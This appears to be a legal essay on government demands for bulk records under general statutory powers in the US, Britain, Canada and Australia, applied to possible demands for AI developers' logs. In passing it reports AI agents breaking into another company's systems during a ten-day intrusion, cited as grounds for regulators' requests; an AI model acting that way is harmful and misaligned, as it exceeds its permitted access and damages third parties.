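The U.S. government's August 2013 white paper, *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata Under Section 215*, is still the fullest defence of reading a general power to cover bulk records. Its argument began with the word "relevant". Courts had applied that word to subpoenas for decades, and Congress presumably adopted their meaning. A record is relevant in this sense if it could reasonably lead to something that bears on the investigation. Courts had therefore enforced demands for whole collections even when only a small part mattered,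 such as 15,000 patient files in a fraud investigation of one doctor. Police similarly copy an entire hard drive to find a few files.

The government next argued that telephone records are useful only in bulk. Officials may learn that a number is suspicious months after the relevant calls, when a company might have deleted the records. Links between numbers also show up only in a large collection. The government said this argument would not justify collecting everyone's medical or library records, because those are not connected to one another in the same way.

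The government also argued that section 215 requires only "reasonable grounds to believe" that records are relevant. It said the section has to reach further than an ordinary lawsuit because it serves investigations that try to prevent attacks by people whom officials haven't yet identified. It added that Congress had rejected proposals in 2006 to limit the section to the records of suspects and their contacts. According to the government, rules on searching and sharing the records protected privacy later in the process, and officials never looked at the great majority of them.

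Finally, the government argued that Congress had approved the collection. Before Congress renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011, the government had given the intelligence committees a classified description of the collection to share with other members. Courts normally presume that when Congress re-enacts a statute unchanged, it accepts the existing interpretation.

In its *Amended Memorandum Opinion* (2013), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted most of this. It reasoned that terrorists' calls were in the records and could be found only by collecting all of them, so all the records were relevant "out of necessity". The court also noted that the statute criminal investigators use to obtain phone records requires "specific and articulable facts". Congress had left that phrase out of section 215, and the court took the omission as deliberate.

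These arguments are better than the programme's later reputation suggests. Their largest gap, which the government openly conceded, is that none of its earlier cases involved collection on this scale.

#### Why the argument failed

Two trial judges reached opposite conclusions about the programme within 11 days in December 2013. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper*, the second, Judge William Pauley, ruled it lawful. The American Civil Liberties Union appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York.

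In the Second Circuit's *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (2015), Judge Gerard Lynch agreed with the government that "relevant" is a broad term. But the statute required records to be relevant to an authorised investigation, and the government never identified a particular one. It referred to counterterrorism investigations in general, which in effect treated the whole effort against terrorism as a single endless investigation. Lynch thought this also made the exclusion for threat assessments meaningless, because the FBI couldn't use section 215 for a preliminary inquiry with a definite subject but was using it to store records for inquiries that nobody had begun.

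The earlier cases didn't help the government much either. The demand for the doctor's files was huge, but it concerned one doctor suspected of fraud and covered a fixed period, whereas the telephone orders covered everybody and had no foreseeable end. They also covered "records that do not yet exist", since the companies had to hand over records of each day's calls as people made them.

Lynch also worried about how far the argument would extend. Congress had used nearly identical words in statutes on school records and telephone billing, and nobody thought those allowed the government to build a database of every student. He expected Congress to permit something so large only "in unmistakable language" and after a real debate. He rejected the claim that Congress had already approved the programme, because the public and many members of Congress did not know about the court's interpretation.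 The House committee had not passed the 2011 description on to other representatives.

Lynch did not decide whether the programme violated the Constitution, so Congress remained free to authorise it explicitly.

Congress was already debating section 215 when he ruled, because the section was about to expire. According to the ACLU, the section briefly lapsed on June 1, 2015. The USA FREEDOM Act became law the next day. It required requests for business records to use a "specific selection term", such as a person, account or device, to limit what the government received. The Act put similar limits on two other intelligence powers so that officials couldn't move the bulk collection there. According to the ACLU, the surveillance court let the old programme restart for a 180-day transition.

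The Act still allowed the government to obtain new telephone records every day for up to 180 days, but only those within two steps of an approved number. The companies kept the rest. This narrower system still collected more than 500 million records in 2017. Companies repeatedly sent the NSA records it had no right to receive, and the agency closed the system by early 2019. Section 215 in its expanded form expired in March 2020.

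### Subpoenas that no judge approved

Section 215 at least required officials to ask a court first. Agencies can issue administrative subpoenas without asking a court, even in criminal investigations, as the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Subpoenas in Criminal Investigations* (2012) explains.

#### The drug agency

Under 21 U.S.C. 876, the Attorney General can demand records that he finds "relevant or material" to an investigation of illegal drugs. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) uses this power on his behalf. In the early 1990s, it began issuing subpoenas that named no suspect and demanded records of every call from the United States to certain countries it linked to the drug trade. Between 2008 and 2013, the DEA also used subpoenas under this statute to collect bulk records of who had bought certain goods.

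The Justice Department stopped the telephone programme in 2013, after the Snowden leaks. The public learned of it in January 2015 from a court filing in the prosecution of a man accused of breaking sanctions on Iran. Investigators had found him by searching the DEA's database, though the case did not involve drugs. The trial judge let prosecutors use the evidence without deciding whether section 876 had authorised the collection.

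The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, published *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas to Collect or Exploit Bulk Data* in 2019. He found that the DEA had never thoroughly assessed whether its statute allowed either collection, though published court decisions gave it reason to doubt this. It had also failed to set a proper policy for keeping and deleting the purchase records. He made recommendations but had no power to declare the collection unlawful.

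Congress did not amend section 876 in response, and the USA FREEDOM Act doesn't cover it. An agency with a similarly worded power could try again, though it would now have to explain why *Clapper* doesn't apply.

#### Customs summonses

A customs statute, 19 U.S.C. 1509, lets officials summon records to check import duties and compliance with customs law. Homeland Security Investigations, which deals with both smuggling and immigration offences, used it to collect records of money transfers. In March 2022, Senator Ron Wyden revealed that eight summonses to two companies had produced about six million records, covering transfers above $500 to or from four south-western states and Mexico. In each summons, the agency demanded records of the next six months of transfers, so most of them did not exist yet. The agency withdrew its summonses after Wyden's staff asked about them.

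Arizona's attorney general had tried something similar under state law. In 2007, a state appeals court refused to make Western Union hand over records of three years of transfers of $300 or more to the Mexican state of Sonora. Three years later, the company agreed to supply transfer records in a settlement. The state thus got much of what the court had said it could not demand through an agreement, somewhat as the federal government did with Anthropic in June 2026.

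Officials have also used customs summonses to try to identify their critics. In 2017, Customs and Border Protection demanded that Twitter identify who ran an account that criticised the administration's immigration policy. Twitter sued, arguing that the account had nothing to do with imports, and the agency withdrew the summons the next day. In 2025, the Department of Homeland Security sent Meta similar summonses about accounts that tracked immigration enforcement in Pennsylvania. An account holder asked a federal court to block the summonses, and the department withdrew them early in 2026.

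Neither case produced a ruling on whether section 1509 extends that far. An agency that withdraws a demand as soon as someone challenges it loses one set of records but avoids a precedent, and it can keep sending the same form to companies that comply. The developers that received the 2024 industry survey didn't sue.

### Two locked iPhones

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate in aid of" their jurisdiction and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". It doesn't mention records. The Supreme Court relied on it in *New York Telephone* to make a phone company help with surveillance. In 2016, the government invoked it against Apple in two cases where police had a valid warrant to search an iPhone but couldn't unlock it.

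| | Brooklyn | San Bernardino |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Drug dealing | A terrorist attack that killed 14 people |
| Help requested | Extract data with a method Apple already had | Write new software to disable security features |
| First ruling | The judge refused the order | The judge granted the order before hearing from Apple |
| How it ended | Somebody gave investigators the passcode | The FBI got in with outside help |

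The Brooklyn case became public in October 2015, when Magistrate Judge James Orenstein unusually asked Apple for its views instead of signing the order. Apple had helped the government with about 70 earlier phones, mostly out of public view. The San Bernardino order was public from the start, and Apple's chief executive attacked it in an open letter.

Orenstein ruled for Apple in February 2016. He found that Apple was too far removed from the crime, that the burden on it was too great and that the government had not proved it needed the help. He also reasoned more generally that Congress had regulated this field. A 1994 law requires telephone companies to build networks that police can wiretap, but exempts information services, and later proposals to extend such duties had failed. He concluded that an order giving the government what Congress had declined to give it was not "agreeable to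 the usages and principles of law".

The government lost the case in which it asked for less. The difference in judges probably explains this better than any rule does. Neither case reached an appeals court. In April 2016, two senators published a draft bill that would have required companies to decrypt data when a court ordered it, but it never became law.

The All Writs Act might help investigators who already have a warrant obtain AI records. A judge could perhaps order OpenAI to run the model behind an attack, or to search its logs for a particular agent. But the Act only supports a proceeding that the court can already hear, so it can't give an agency an inspection power that no other statute grants.

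### What Congress's silence proves

Orenstein treated years of failed proposals as evidence against the government. The Supreme Court has usually been more sceptical of such evidence. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990), it called failed proposals "a particularly dangerous ground" for interpreting an earlier statute. A bill can fail because members of Congress dislike the idea, but also because they think existing law already covers it, disagree over another clause or run out of time.

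Both sides infer what Congress intended from failed legislation when it suits them, and the inference is equally weak for both. The government cited failed amendments to section 215 as evidence that Congress wanted a broad power, and the renewals of 2010 and 2011 as evidence that it approved of the bulk collection. Civil-liberties lawyers tend to cite failed bills that would have widened surveillance as evidence that Congress wanted to limit it.

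The argument that Congress withheld a power is stronger when Congress voted down the power that officials later claim, as in *Youngstown*, than when a bill merely failed to pass. Orenstein's best evidence was the exemption in the 1994 law, because Congress had enacted it. A developer resisting a demand for AI logs should therefore look for limits in existing statutes before relying on failed AI bills.

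The government could argue that Congress approved BIS's use of the Defense Production Act to collect information from AI companies. BIS openly used section 705 for this in 2024, and Congress has since extended the Act without forbidding it. That record is much more public than the one in *Clapper*. But by then no court had endorsed BIS's interpretation, President Trump had already revoked the order behind it, and Congress was passing short extensions to keep the whole Act from expiring. I would be surprised if a judge treated those extensions as approval of an AI reporting system.

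### Where stretched readings break

The failed claims most consistently lacked a particular investigation. In *Bisceglia*, officials could point to two deposits and ask who had made them. In *Peters* and *Clapper*, they wanted the records first and expected to find suspects in them. The number of records mattered less. The Coinbase summons covered millions of transactions, but the judge upheld it after tying it to a plausible group of tax evaders.

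Claims also tend to fail when their reasoning has no obvious limit, or when the agency has gone decades without using the power that way. Demanding records that don't exist yet weakens a claim further, because no one can know whether those records will be relevant. Secrecy lets officials avoid objections for years, but it usually weakens their claim in the end, because they can't then argue that Congress or the public accepted what they were doing.

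Of these cases, only the NSA's telephone programme went through all three stages of secret use, exposure and a new statute. The tax dispute was public from the start. The DEA's telephone collection ended after the NSA's came to light, more than a year before the public learned of the DEA's own. The customs collection ended after a senator's staff asked about it. Neither led to a new statute. Much depended on whether someone refused to comply. A small-town banker and the manager of a labour camp made the government go to court for their files, but by 2013 no recipient of a section 215 order had challenged one.

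The few frontier developers are rich enough to object to a demand for records, but they also need the government's goodwill, which may matter more to them than the cost of a lawsuit. Users are in a worse position to object because they may never learn that an agency has asked for their conversations.

An agency could easily adapt the government's argument in *Clapper* to AI. It might say that signs of a dangerous model are scattered through millions of logs, that nobody knows in advance which logs contain them, and that the developer may delete those logs before anyone finds out. OpenAI's search of past training runs after the July attack lends this some support. The argument is more defensible for agents' logs than it was for phone calls, because the developer's own conduct is in question and many test logs contain little about private individuals. The incident demand doesn't need this argument,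 because an intrusion over ten days resembles the strange deposits in Kentucky, where investigators had a known event to explain.

Users' conversations are more like the telephone records in *Clapper*, but more sensitive. The judges there worried that a list of calls could reveal an illness or a love affair, and a chatbot's logs may contain the user's own account of either. An agency that wanted three months of everybody's chats to look for a few would-be attackers would have the same trouble as the immigration officer in Walla Walla. It might have more success asking for a sample. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and others. But that was a lawsuit between private parties, with defined claims about OpenAI's own conduct.

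The continuous demand has most of the features that led the court in *Clapper* to reject the telephone programme, including coverage of future records and no end date. *Clapper* doesn't settle the question for every statute, because Lynch relied heavily on the words "authorized investigation". Section 705 expressly allows industry studies, and the FTC can use section 6(b) without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. Neither power requires a particular investigation, but both suit reports and surveys much better than a continuous supply of raw logs. An agency would have a better chance if it borrowed the idea of a selection term and asked, for a fixed period, only for the logs of agents that had contacted a named outside server.

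## British, Canadian and Australian disputes over general powers

American phone companies gave the NSA their records under orders from a secret court. British companies supplied similar records because a minister told them to, under a section of a 1984 statute that doesn't mention records. British judges found that the section did give the minister this power, and then had to decide whether the power was public and controlled enough to be lawful. Judge Lynch didn't go that far in the American case because he found that section 215 did not authorise the collection.

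### Section 94 and the regular feeds

Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 let a senior minister give directions to a telecommunications company in the interests of national security or foreign relations. Directions could be "of a general character" or require the company to do "a particular thing", and the company had to obey. The minister was supposed to consult the company first and put a copy of the direction before Parliament, but could withhold the copy if the minister thought disclosure would harm national security, foreign relations or somebody's commercial interests. The minister could also forbid the company to reveal anything about the direction.

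GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, first obtained such a direction for bulk communications data in 1998, and did so regularly from 2001. MI5, the domestic security service, followed in 2005. Communications data shows who contacted whom, when, where and by what means, but not what they said. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Privacy International and Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2016) records that MI5 generally kept the data for a year and that about 5% of GCHQ's original intelligence reports relied on it at least partly. According to an official review from July 2016, every direction then in force required "regular feeds" of data. Britain had therefore operated something very like the continuous demand for about 15 years, but for telephone and internet records rather than AI logs.

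The public did not know about the collection, and ministers did not explain it when Parliament passed a new surveillance statute in 2000 or amended section 94 in 2003. Privacy International, a campaign group, added section 94 to an existing lawsuit in September 2015. The government acknowledged the collection that November, when it presented a draft bill to replace the power. No telecommunications company is known to have challenged a direction in court, and the secrecy clause would have made public complaint hard.

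### Why the tribunal found a power

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about Britain's intelligence agencies. In its October 2016 ruling, it first found that domestic law authorised the collection, and left the European Convention on Human Rights for later.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal first considered what Parliament would have had in mind in 1984, when Britain had no commercial mobile network and no public internet. The agencies might have wanted billing records and the names behind unlisted telephone numbers. Another section of the 1984 Act made it a crime for telephone staff to disclose a customer's billing records except in the course of their duty, and only section 94 could create a duty to give those records to the government. Ministers could already order phone taps. The tribunal therefore saw no reason to think Parliament had excluded the "lesser intrusion"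 of handing over billing records.

The US Supreme Court later rejected much the same argument in *Learning Resources*, where the government claimed that a power to block imports must include the milder power to tax them. The argument is more convincing here because the two sections fit together, but it shows only that a minister could obtain some customers' bills. The tribunal moved from there to everybody's records, and from landline bills to mobile-phone locations and internet connections, with little explanation. The American judges in *Clapper* could measure the size of the NSA's collection against the word "relevant", but section 94 had no such word. It originally let a minister give any direction he considered "requisite or expedient", and he did not have to consider the direction necessary and proportionate until 2003.

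Privacy International's lawyer relied on the principle of legality, under which general words in a statute don't override basic rights. The government answered that Convention rights to privacy are qualified, so a statute can interfere with them without overriding them. The tribunal gave the principle little weight, partly because the Human Rights Act 1998 had taken over much of its role.

The lawyer's other argument was that in 2000 Parliament had created a detailed scheme for obtaining the same data, with notices that expired after a month, and that ministers could not use an older general power to avoid it. He cited a 1999 case about baby walkers, in which a council in Liverpool had issued a press release saying that ten models had failed safety tests. The council wanted to stop sales without serving a formal suspension notice, which the distributors could have challenged before magistrates.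 The court ruled that the council could not use its general powers to get round the specific procedure.

The tribunal distinguished that case mainly because the 2000 Act expressly preserved other powers to obtain information. Section 94 was also limited to telecommunications and to two purposes, unlike a council's general powers. The agencies could therefore lawfully obtain the same data under either section 94 or the 2000 Act, and could choose the one with fewer conditions. A legislature that passes a detailed AI statute but leaves older powers in place could produce the same result.

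### "In accordance with the law"

Article 8 of the Convention protects private life and correspondence. A government may interfere with them only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and necessary in a democratic society for an accepted purpose, such as national security. Having a statute is only the first part of being in accordance with the law. The law must also be:

- accessible, so that people can find the rules;
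- foreseeable, so that they can tell in general terms what officials may do;
- guarded against abuse, so that officials don't have unlimited discretion.

Foreseeability is a modest requirement in national-security cases. A suspect needn't be able to predict when MI5 will look at his records. The government may also keep some detailed procedures secret, as long as the public rules give a fair idea of how much discretion officials have. But the Investigatory Powers Tribunal treated supervision by independent commissioners as very important, and sometimes decisive.

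The tribunal had just decided that section 94 had a basis in domestic law. Anyone could read the section, but not the agencies' internal rules for using it. Nobody could have worked out from the published text that ministers were collecting records about most of the population. The government argued that the public already knew its agencies obtained communications data by other means. The tribunal was not persuaded, because there was no code of practice for this collection and nobody had explained it to Parliament.

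The controls were also too weak. Two commissioners had examined parts of the system, but no statute required them to, and the division of responsibility between them was unclear. One had looked only at how staff accessed the data, not at whether ministers should have ordered it in the first place.

The tribunal concluded that the collection breached Article 8 until November 4, 2015, and complied with it from then on. On that day the government admitted the practice and published its rules for handling the data, and a commissioner was taking on fuller supervision. The wording of section 94, the general power used for the collection, did not change.

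That made compliance rather easy. The tribunal accepted directions with no end date because other rules limited how long the agencies could keep the data. It didn't require a judge to approve the directions. Although the agencies had broken the law by collecting the data, the tribunal said that people with no reason to think anyone had examined their data would not necessarily have a personal claim. An independent review by the barrister David Anderson in August 2016 found a proven operational case for collecting data in bulk.

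Later rulings were less favourable to section 94. In 2018, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal found that some directions had been so general that foreign secretaries had in effect let GCHQ choose what companies must supply. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that member states could not make companies hand over everybody's communications data indiscriminately, even for national security. In *Privacy International v SSFCA & Ors* (2021), the tribunal applied that ruling to section 94 and found the scheme incompatible with EU law. Britain has since left the EU but is still party to the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights required independent approval at the outset for bulk interception of communications, so a British government that revived the old system of ministerial directions would probably lose a challenge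 there.

Parliament replaced section 94 with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. An agency that wants communications data in bulk now needs a warrant that states what it may look for. The minister must consider the warrant necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner (a serving or retired senior judge) must approve it. The warrant lasts six months unless the minister renews it with the commissioner's approval. The civil-liberties group Liberty claimed that the Act's bulk powers still violated the Convention, but Singh and Holgate (2019), the two High Court judges who first heard the case, rejected the claim.

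### General warrants and "specified" property

Privacy International had more success against a different power. Section 5 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets a minister issue a warrant for the agencies to interfere with property "so specified", meaning specified in the warrant. GCHQ used this power to hack computers and phones. The tribunal had held in 2016 that a warrant could specify a whole class of property, including equipment belonging to people nobody had identified when the minister signed. The test was whether someone could work out what the description covered.

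The group first had to establish that it could challenge the tribunal's ruling in the ordinary courts, because a statute provided that no court could question the tribunal's decisions. In 2019, the UK Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that the High Court could review those decisions for legal mistakes. In *Privacy International v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2021), the High Court then ruled that the tribunal had read section 5 too broadly.

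The High Court started from the eighteenth-century cases against general warrants, including *Entick v. Carrington*. It treated the objection to such warrants as a basic principle of the common law, which Parliament could override only with clear words, and held that the word "specified" was not clear enough. An officer must be able to tell from the warrant which property, or whose property, it covers. If the officer has to decide who counts as a suspect, the warrant is too general. The government argued that national security required more flexibility, but the court applied the same rule of interpretation.

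Privacy International won here but lost on domestic law in the section 94 case partly because section 94 allowed directions of a general character, while section 5 required the minister to specify the property. The more important reason is probably that English judges have condemned general warrants since the 1760s but have no similar tradition of stopping ministers from ordering a company to hand over its customers' records. As in *Morgan Grenfell*, the clear-statement rule was strongest where judges already recognised the right as fundamental.

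The 2016 Act had already given ministers an express power to authorise hacking against groups of people or devices, which reduced the ruling's effect on hacking. The ruling still limits section 5, which agencies can use for other interference with property.

### What "lawful authority" meant in Canada

In 2007, a detective in Saskatoon found child sexual abuse images in a folder that somebody was sharing over the internet. He could see the computer's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, but not who owned the computer. Without getting a court order, he asked the internet provider, Shaw, for the customer's name and address, and Shaw supplied them. The account belonged to Matthew Spencer's sister. Spencer lived with her, and police found the images on his computer.

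The police claimed that Canada's privacy statute for businesses gave them authority to obtain the customer's details. The statute let a company disclose personal information without the customer's consent to a government body that had "identified its lawful authority to obtain the information". The government's argument was circular, because the statute permitted disclosure only if the police already had authority.

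In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected the argument. Justice Thomas Cromwell held that the police had carried out a search, because the name and address would reveal what a particular person had been doing anonymously online. "Lawful authority" required more than a police request. Police could have that authority in an emergency, under a reasonable law, or where nobody would reasonably expect the information to be private. The Criminal Code provision that let police ask people for voluntary help gave them no new power to search.

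The court still let prosecutors use the evidence against Spencer because the detective had reasonably believed he was acting lawfully and the offence was serious. But after the ruling, police could no longer rely on a company's cooperation in place of a legal power. In 2024, the same court extended similar protection to IP addresses in *R. v. Bykovets*, by five votes to four.

The decision limits what a company can consent to on behalf of its customers. A developer may let officials read its safety tests, since the secrets in them are mostly its own, but it can't waive its users' constitutional protection by giving their names or conversations to the police.

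### The Canadian bill

*Spencer* left Parliament free to pass a "reasonable law", but the government took more than a decade to propose a dedicated power to obtain subscriber details. The first version of that power, in Bill C-2 of June 2025, would have let police and intelligence officers, without a judge's approval, demand several kinds of information from anyone who provided services to the public. According to Mondaq's *Bill C‑22*, critics thought this might conflict with the Supreme Court's rulings on subscriber information.

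The government removed those provisions and introduced a narrower bill, C-22, on March 12, 2026. Under C-22, officials could make the demand without a judge's approval only to telecommunications companies, and only to ask whether the company served a particular customer. Police would still need a court order to get the customer's identity, but Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee, Report Stage* (2026) reported that the bill lowers the standard for that order to "reasonable grounds to suspect". That part of the bill answers *Spencer* fairly directly, because it gives police an express power and defines when they can use it.

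The other part is closer to section 94. The public safety minister could secretly order electronic service providers to keep data about their users' communications and build systems that give officials access (Global News, *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes*). The House of Commons added a requirement that an independent review agency examine each order within 30 days. It also cut the maximum retention period from a year to six months and limited each order to two years. In *Midnight Madness*, Geist (2026) considered these changes real improvements but insufficient.

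Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, also objected to how the Commons handled the bill in June. Committee members voted past midnight on amendments that they could not debate and the public could not see, and the full House then approved the bill without a recorded vote. Lord Hoffmann justified the principle of legality by saying that legislators should face openly what they are doing to people's rights. A specific statute is better evidence than a vague one that they did so, but it doesn't prove that they did.

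A Senate committee examined the bill more closely and made 11 amendments, including a requirement that measures be "necessary and proportionate", which the bill's sponsor and police witnesses had opposed. But the committee refused to limit the duty to data that companies already collect, according to Geist's *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026). In defence of the bill, a spokesman for the minister said Canada was the only member of the G7 or of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance without a lawful-access statute, according to The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026). More than 20 civil-society groups described the bill as "an impending catastrophe".

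On December 3, the Senate passed the amended bill by 58 votes to 6. Geist's (2026) *I Obviously Believe It Can* reported that the Senate had first voted 49 to 13 against a proposal to protect encryption more firmly. The bill then went back to the Commons and had not become law as of December 4. That evening, the minister reportedly gave notice that he would accept some of the Senate's changes but reject annual statistics on how often officials use the powers. Members of the Commons were to debate his motion the following week, according to HeadTopics' *Gary Anandasangaree Rejects Key Senate Amendments to Bill C-22*.

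Under the bill, a company that offers a chatbot in Canada would probably count as an electronic service provider, so it might have to keep records of when and how people used the service. The bill would do little to help officials obtain a developer's dangerous-capability results or internal test logs, because its purpose is to help police and intelligence officers obtain information about users.

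### Australia's side door

Australia tried to reduce the number of public bodies that could obtain telecommunications data. A 2015 statute made companies keep certain data about their customers' calls and internet use for two years. In return, Parliament limited access mainly to the national security service and about 20 listed agencies, such as police forces and anti-corruption commissions. Officials in those agencies had to consider whether each intrusion on privacy was justified and proportionate, and an ombudsman inspected the agencies' records.

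Other bodies continued to get the data by combining two older provisions. The Telecommunications Act 1997 generally forbids companies to disclose customers' information, but section 280 makes an exception if another law requires or authorises the disclosure. Many public bodies' own statutes give them a general power to demand information from anyone. A local council investigating illegal dumping, for example, could use such a power to ask a phone company who owned a number, and section 280 would allow the company to answer.

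The industry's trade association told Parliament's intelligence and security committee that dozens of bodies outside the list, including local councils, were still asking for data. The 2015 scheme's privacy test and ombudsman inspections did not cover these requests, and nobody kept a complete count of them.

*Spencer* would not have stopped the Australian bodies from getting the data, because they had separate powers to obtain it, while the Canadian police had relied only on an exception in a privacy statute. A better objection would have been that Australia's Parliament decided in 2015 who could see the data, and that a general power should not override that decision. This resembles the argument about baby walkers, but section 280's reference to other laws would have helped the councils, much as the saving clause in Britain's 2000 Act helped MI5. No court appears to have settled the point.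 *Coco* might have helped a company argue that a council's general power didn't cover private communications records, but a phone company had little reason to fight over one customer's details.

In October 2020, the committee recommended repealing the exception in section 280(1)(b). It also wanted Parliament to ensure that only the national security service and the listed agencies could authorise disclosure, and that they could not get the data by any other route. The government later accepted the need to close the gap but tied the change to a much larger rewrite of Australia's surveillance laws. Parliament does not appear to have repealed the exception.

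### Secret and open-ended demands for AI logs

A British minister could no longer use section 94 to get secret access to a developer's logs. The 2016 Act partly replaced it with the national security notice, which requires a telecommunications operator to take steps that the minister considers necessary. The Act defines an operator broadly, and the definition may include a company that stores users' messages to a chatbot. But a judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the minister can't use it mainly to do something that requires a warrant. Using it to obtain logs of a laboratory test that involved no customers would stretch a power that Parliament designed for communications services.

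The Convention would require public rules making clear that officials can demand this kind of record, and independent oversight of how they use that power, but the minister wouldn't have to announce each demand. Those protections matter most for the demand for users' conversations, because it concerns their private lives. The demand for evaluation records might involve no personal data, so a developer would have a weaker Article 8 argument against it, even if the minister kept it secret. Section 94 wouldn't have helped the minister obtain conversations anyway, because the tribunal held that it couldn't authorise the interception of what people said.

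The 2021 ruling directly concerns warrants for interfering with property, so it would apply if GCHQ hacked a developer's servers under section 5, but not automatically if a regulator requested files in writing. A developer could still use the ruling's reasoning against a demand for every log that officials thought might show dangerous behaviour, because nobody could tell from the demand which logs it covered. Officials could reduce this problem by demanding the logs of every agent that used a named server over ten days, which would leave much less to their judgment.

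The section 94 case gives some support for requiring a continuous feed, since the tribunal accepted directions without an end date. But phone companies already kept the data for billing, and the directions went to an industry that Parliament had named. A minister who wanted live training logs would need a statute that covered AI developers and would also have to satisfy the stricter Convention rulings made after 2016.

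Australia's experience suggests that open-ended access can develop through many small requests. If a privacy law lets a developer disclose users' records whenever another law authorises it, dozens of agencies could each ask for a few conversations under their own general powers. Each request might look reasonable to the company's lawyers, and unless the agencies had to report their requests, nobody outside the company would know how many there had been.

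## Rights and other statutes that limit access

An agency's demand for records can fail even if its powers plainly cover them. In the United States, the main obstacles are the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 statute that limits what online services may reveal about their users. A developer may also object that a demand would expose its trade secrets, include confidential legal advice or force it to speak.

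Unlike the European Convention test that British judges applied to section 94, the Fourth Amendment applies only if officials carried out a search or seizure. If they didn't, it gives no protection, even if the law behind the demand is vague.

### Inspectors at the door

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that a business has Fourth Amendment rights in the parts of its premises that aren't open to the public, and that Congress could not remove those rights just by authorising inspections. The owner of an electrical and plumbing firm had refused to let a federal safety inspector into its working areas, although a statute allowed inspectors to enter workplaces without a warrant.

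The Court made the warrant fairly easy to get. An inspector doesn't need evidence that a particular firm broke the law. He only has to show a judge that he chose the firm under a neutral plan for enforcing the statute. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets officials inspect premises. If OpenAI refused them entry, they could seek a warrant on the ground that they were inspecting every company above a certain computing threshold. They would have more trouble if they had singled out a company that had quarrelled with the administration.

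Officials can inspect a closely regulated business without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers visited a Brooklyn junkyard where Joseph Burger took cars apart. State law required him to have a licence and a list of his vehicles, and he had neither. The officers searched the yard and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the search by six votes to three, on the view that people in such a trade should expect inspectors. It set three conditions:

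1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. The regulation would not work properly without warrantless inspections.
3. The statute warns owners to expect inspections, and limits when, where and how far inspectors may search.

The Court has kept the category of closely regulated industries small. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a city ordinance required hotels to keep a register of guests and show it to any police officer who asked. The city argued that hotels were closely regulated because they needed licences and had to meet hygiene rules, but the Court disagreed by five votes to four. It had recognised only four such industries (alcohol, guns, mining and car junkyards), and it reasoned that if rules as ordinary as the city's were enough, almost every business would count as closely regulated.

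The best argument for adding frontier AI to the list of closely regulated industries is that it is dangerous. The majority in *Patel* said that nothing about running a hotel poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". OpenAI would have difficulty saying the same of models that broke into another company's systems. Being a new industry wouldn't rule frontier AI out. When the Court upheld warrantless mine inspections in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), it gave nuclear power as an example of a new industry that could qualify.

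But a dangerous industry isn't necessarily closely regulated. Nobody needs a federal licence to train a frontier model, and Executive Order 14409 expressly ruled one out. A court would therefore probably hold that, for now, inspectors need a warrant. Congress could change this by requiring licences, setting detailed operating rules and creating an inspection programme with clear limits. An agency couldn't do it by reading a general power broadly, because *Burger* requires a statute to give companies notice of when officials may inspect and how far they may look, and general powers seldom do.

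### A chance to object first

*Patel* also limits how officials may demand records. The hotels did not challenge their duty to keep registers. The Court struck down the ordinance because a hotelkeeper who refused an officer's demand risked six months in jail and could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. A subpoena normally allows that review, which is one reason courts can enforce subpoenas under the lenient *Morton Salt* test without requiring a warrant.

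A standing duty to hand over records is harder to defend. In 2018, New York City passed an ordinance requiring home-sharing platforms to send the city monthly reports on their local hosts, including names, addresses and earnings. In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), a federal judge blocked the ordinance before it took effect. He found it probably unreasonable because the city was demanding nearly everything the companies knew about their hosts, every month, without suspecting any particular host of breaking the law. The city later settled for a narrower ordinance.

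The government can cite *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report large cash transactions and specified exactly which ones to report. A duty to report every serious AI incident, with "serious" clearly defined, would resemble those rules, while a duty to transmit all training and deployment logs would be closer to the New York ordinance.

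### Conversations on a company's servers

Users' conversations raise a different problem because the user wrote them but the company holds them. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that a bank's customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips he had given the bank. It applied the same rule to dialled telephone numbers three years later. Under this third-party doctrine, a person who reveals something to a company takes the risk that the company will pass it on, so officials who obtain it from the company are not carrying out a search.

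In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to a week of a robbery suspect's phone-location records. It reasoned that the records revealed far more than bank slips and that the suspect had not shared them in any ordinary sense, since a phone creates them whenever it connects to the network.

The US Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026. Police investigating the robbery of a Virginia credit union had obtained a warrant for Google's location data on every phone within 150 metres. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users. The police cut the list to nine and then three, and Google named those three. The government argued that collecting only two hours of data was not a search and that users had chosen to turn on Google's tracking. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. Justice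 Kagan, writing for five justices, held that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

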